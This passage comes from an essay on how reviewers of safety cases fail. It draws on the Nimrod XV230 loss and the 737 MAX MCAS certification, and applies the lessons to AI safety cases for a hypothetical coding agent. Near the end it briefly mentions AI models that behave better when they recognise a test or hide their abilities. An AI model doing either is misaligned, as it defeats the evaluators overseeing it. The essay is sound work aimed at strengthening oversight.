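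A careful reader with some knowledge of the aircraft would have found much more. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up after the review, lists several false statements in the case. According to the case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the bay, which had neither, and the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight. Fuel leaks were rated improbable, at one per million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was leaking about once a fortnight. If the rate applied to each aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce that many leaks, which would take about 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night.

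Any mechanic who repaired those leaks could have corrected the figure. But operators at the Nimrod's base did not know the safety case existed, and the full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. None of the three organisations that read or approved the case flew the aircraft or repaired its leaks.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Such conclusions are easier to reach in hindsight, but this one is well supported, because BAE Systems had already listed the hazard as H73 and someone only had to finish assessing it. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

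### A small function grows

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down even when the aircraft's actual angle was safe.

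Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp, high-speed turns, then adapted it to work at low speeds too, where it needed to move the tail further. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, listed a limit of 0.6 degrees of tail movement per activation. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. FAA engineers who had worked from the earlier figure learned of the new one only after the first crash.

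The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), confirms that Boeing did not update some of the required certification documents when it changed MCAS, and did not consistently update its analysis of what could go wrong. Boeing also never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function. The information was spread across so many documents that the reviewers found it hard to tell whether Boeing had shown full compliance.

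On 29 October 2018, MCAS forced down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading had triggered the software.

### What the regulator did not see

Under *delegated certification*, the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees check parts of an aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees had a duty to represent the FAA when they judged whether a design met the rules. An FAA office supervised them and kept some decisions for itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated a high percentage of the approvals.

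The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several facts that people at Boeing knew and the FAA did not, or did not fully understand. Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Together with the technical review, it gives this picture:

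| What people at Boeing knew | What happened to the information |
|---|---|
| MCAS was a significant new function | In 2013 an employee representing the FAA agreed to a plan to describe it as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and more pilot training |
| A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing did not share the result with the FAA or airlines, and no rule required it to |
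| Another concern, raised in 2016 by an employee representing the FAA, was that MCAS might activate repeatedly or act on faulty sensor data | Colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and the FAA did not hear of them |
| MCAS could move the tail without a command from the pilots | The pilots' manual left it out, so the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of it |

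The last row is especially serious because Boeing's argument relied on pilots as the final safeguard to correct a malfunction, but most of them did not know MCAS existed.

The two reports differ over delegation. The committee's staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's oversight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that most aviation authorities delegate, and says that the amount of delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays involved. In this case the FAA did not stay involved enough. It had too few specialists, some had little experience of key parts of the aircraft, and its "inadequate awareness" of MCAS left it unable to judge Boeing's plans independently.

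The second view seems more accurate, because in 2016 an employee doing the FAA's work under delegation identified the problems that later caused both crashes, but had no dependable way to report them to someone who could stop the design. The technical review also received reports of undue pressure on such employees, and recommended that they be able to speak directly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. That would have taken less effort than having the FAA repeat all their work.

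Better access would not have helped if the FAA's managers ignored what its engineers found. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts on potentially unsafe designs and sided with Boeing. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents thought that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them.

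Boeing and the FAA both suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations. If so, a compliance audit of the 737 MAX could have found no violations. The technical review's chairman wrote in his covering letter that as systems become more complex, rules are less likely to anticipate every situation, so following all of them does not ensure safety.

### How a weak claim gets past several readers

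Another reader reduces the risk only if they look at the evidence. Suppose three readers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing the main flaw in the coding agent's safety case. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent. If the second and third sign because the first did, the chance is still 30 per cent, but the company can now advertise three approvals. The risk may even rise, since the first reader may take less care when two others are due to check the work.

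In both aircraft programmes, assumptions came to look like established results as they passed between documents. For the Nimrod, a fire hazard that nobody had properly assessed came to be listed as "Tolerable". For the 737 MAX, Boeing took from official guidance the assumption that pilots would immediately counter strong forces on the controls. Boeing's own simulator test gave it reason to doubt this, and the crews in the accidents later did not respond as assumed. In the coding agent's case, the claim that similar firms notice a faulty release within an hour might be summarised as "engineers reverse faults within an hour". A reader of the summary would not know that the company had never timed its own engineers. Authors can prevent this by including a claim's label and source every time they summarise it.

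Approvals also stayed in force after the designs they covered had changed. The FAA's rule for modified aircraft requires an assessment of each change and the areas it affects. The technical review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with their combined effect. The Nimrod's fire risk built up in a similar way. Its makers fitted the hot pipe in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989.

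A company could widen the coding agent's authority just as gradually. It might let the agent merge changes to the billing service, later read customer records to test those changes, and eventually resend invoices after fixing an error. Each step looks minor, but together they would allow the agent to send every customer a wrong invoice with no person involved. An approval should state the limit it depends on, such as the 0.6 degrees for MCAS, and lapse automatically when anyone exceeds that limit.

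Readers also confused the existence of a document with its quality. QinetiQ's approval of reports it had not read is the extreme case, and a compliance audit that checks only the paperwork is a milder one. The Military Aviation Authority quotes a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who complained that auditors chased paper trails and that the question of whether the safety case itself was adequate "is seldom asked". A false claim about a safeguard can go undetected through many such audits. Nobody checked whether the Nimrod's bay had fire suppression, just as nobody at Anthropic noticed for eleven months that its filters were off for contractors' chats.

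Finally, nobody reopened the case after warning signs. A hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots which procedure to follow if the tail moved unexpectedly, but let the 737 MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, more than four months later. If the approval had listed the events that would end it, as the coding agent's approval should, the FAA would have found it harder to justify this delay.

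### Does reviewing the argument work?

These accidents show how readers can fail, but not how often they do. The certification process that approved the 737 MAX had also helped produce an excellent safety record. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation also contributed, so nobody can say how much of that record is due to document review.

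Research has not settled the question either. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, like Buhl and colleagues, find little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. They cite a 2017 study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill for NASA in support of the benefits that supporters claim. That study drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners, so it is better evidence of what experienced people believe than of whether they are right. Habli and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who has suggested that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored.

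Supporters of safety cases can argue that people doing the job properly would have dealt with H73. Critics can answer that the Nimrod's safety case gave false reassurance, and that without it the ministry might have worried more about an ageing aircraft that leaked fuel. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) partly agreed with the critics, saying that safety cases had in some places led to "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. But he wanted to reform them rather than abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the organisation's own people write them and an independent regulator check them.

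The reader's skill probably matters a good deal. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warns that organisations train people to write safety cases but often overlook the different skills needed to criticise them, and that elaborate diagrams can make reviewers overconfident. These are judgments from experience, but the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives some support to the point about skills, since its more experienced reviewers spotted more of the problems.

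A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could plant 20 flaws in a realistic safety case, as engineers plant faults in code to test the coding agent's checks, and give copies to several groups of reviewers. Some groups would have only the text, and others would also have the logs and a chance to question the authors. Counting the flaws each group found would show how much a second reader adds and how much depends on access to the logs and authors. The test would not measure how well reviewers find flaws that nobody thought to plant, but it would be much better than arguing from famous accidents.

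### How far the comparison with AI holds

Aircraft reviewers know roughly how many flights take place and how many end in a crash, and the Nimrod's maintenance records were enough to refute the claim that leaks were improbable. Nobody has comparable figures for catastrophes caused by AI, so someone reviewing an AI safety case has fewer ways to catch an optimistic estimate and may be tempted to rely on the lack of accidents so far.

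The Nimrod shows why relying on uneventful use is risky. Thirty years of flying had not removed the fire hazard, and had made people less inclined to look for it. METR also relied partly on uneventful public use when it accepted Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6. METR disclosed this, but a later reader who sees only that it agreed could easily repeat the Nimrod team's mistake.

AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017. At one major model every 110 days, an AI developer would release about 15 in that time. If Boeing's documents fell behind one changing function in nearly five years, a developer's documents could fall behind in weeks. But developers have the advantage that they can enforce limits with software. A company could automatically block any new permission for the coding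 agent until someone records a matching approval, which would have been hard to do for modifications to a Nimrod in a hangar.

The greatest difference between aircraft and AI is in engineering theory. Once investigators knew where the fuel went and how hot the pipe was, they could explain the Nimrod fire with ordinary physics, and a competent engineer could have predicted it from the drawings. Nobody can yet predict what a trained model will do from its weights in the same way. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, which an aircraft part cannot do. According to the Military Aviation Authority, commercial aviation can divide its safety argument between manufacturer, maintenance company and airline because it works in a stable and well-understood setting. AI developers and their customers don't, so dividing the argument between them would be more likely to leave gaps.

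The comparison with AI is strongest for the failures that had little to do with scientific understanding. QinetiQ could have read the reports without knowing more about fuel systems, and Boeing could have sent the FAA the updated figure without any advance in flight control. AI companies and their auditors can already avoid similar mistakes. Avoiding them would not reveal whether a model is hiding its abilities, but it would at least ensure that someone had read the company's admission that it does not know.
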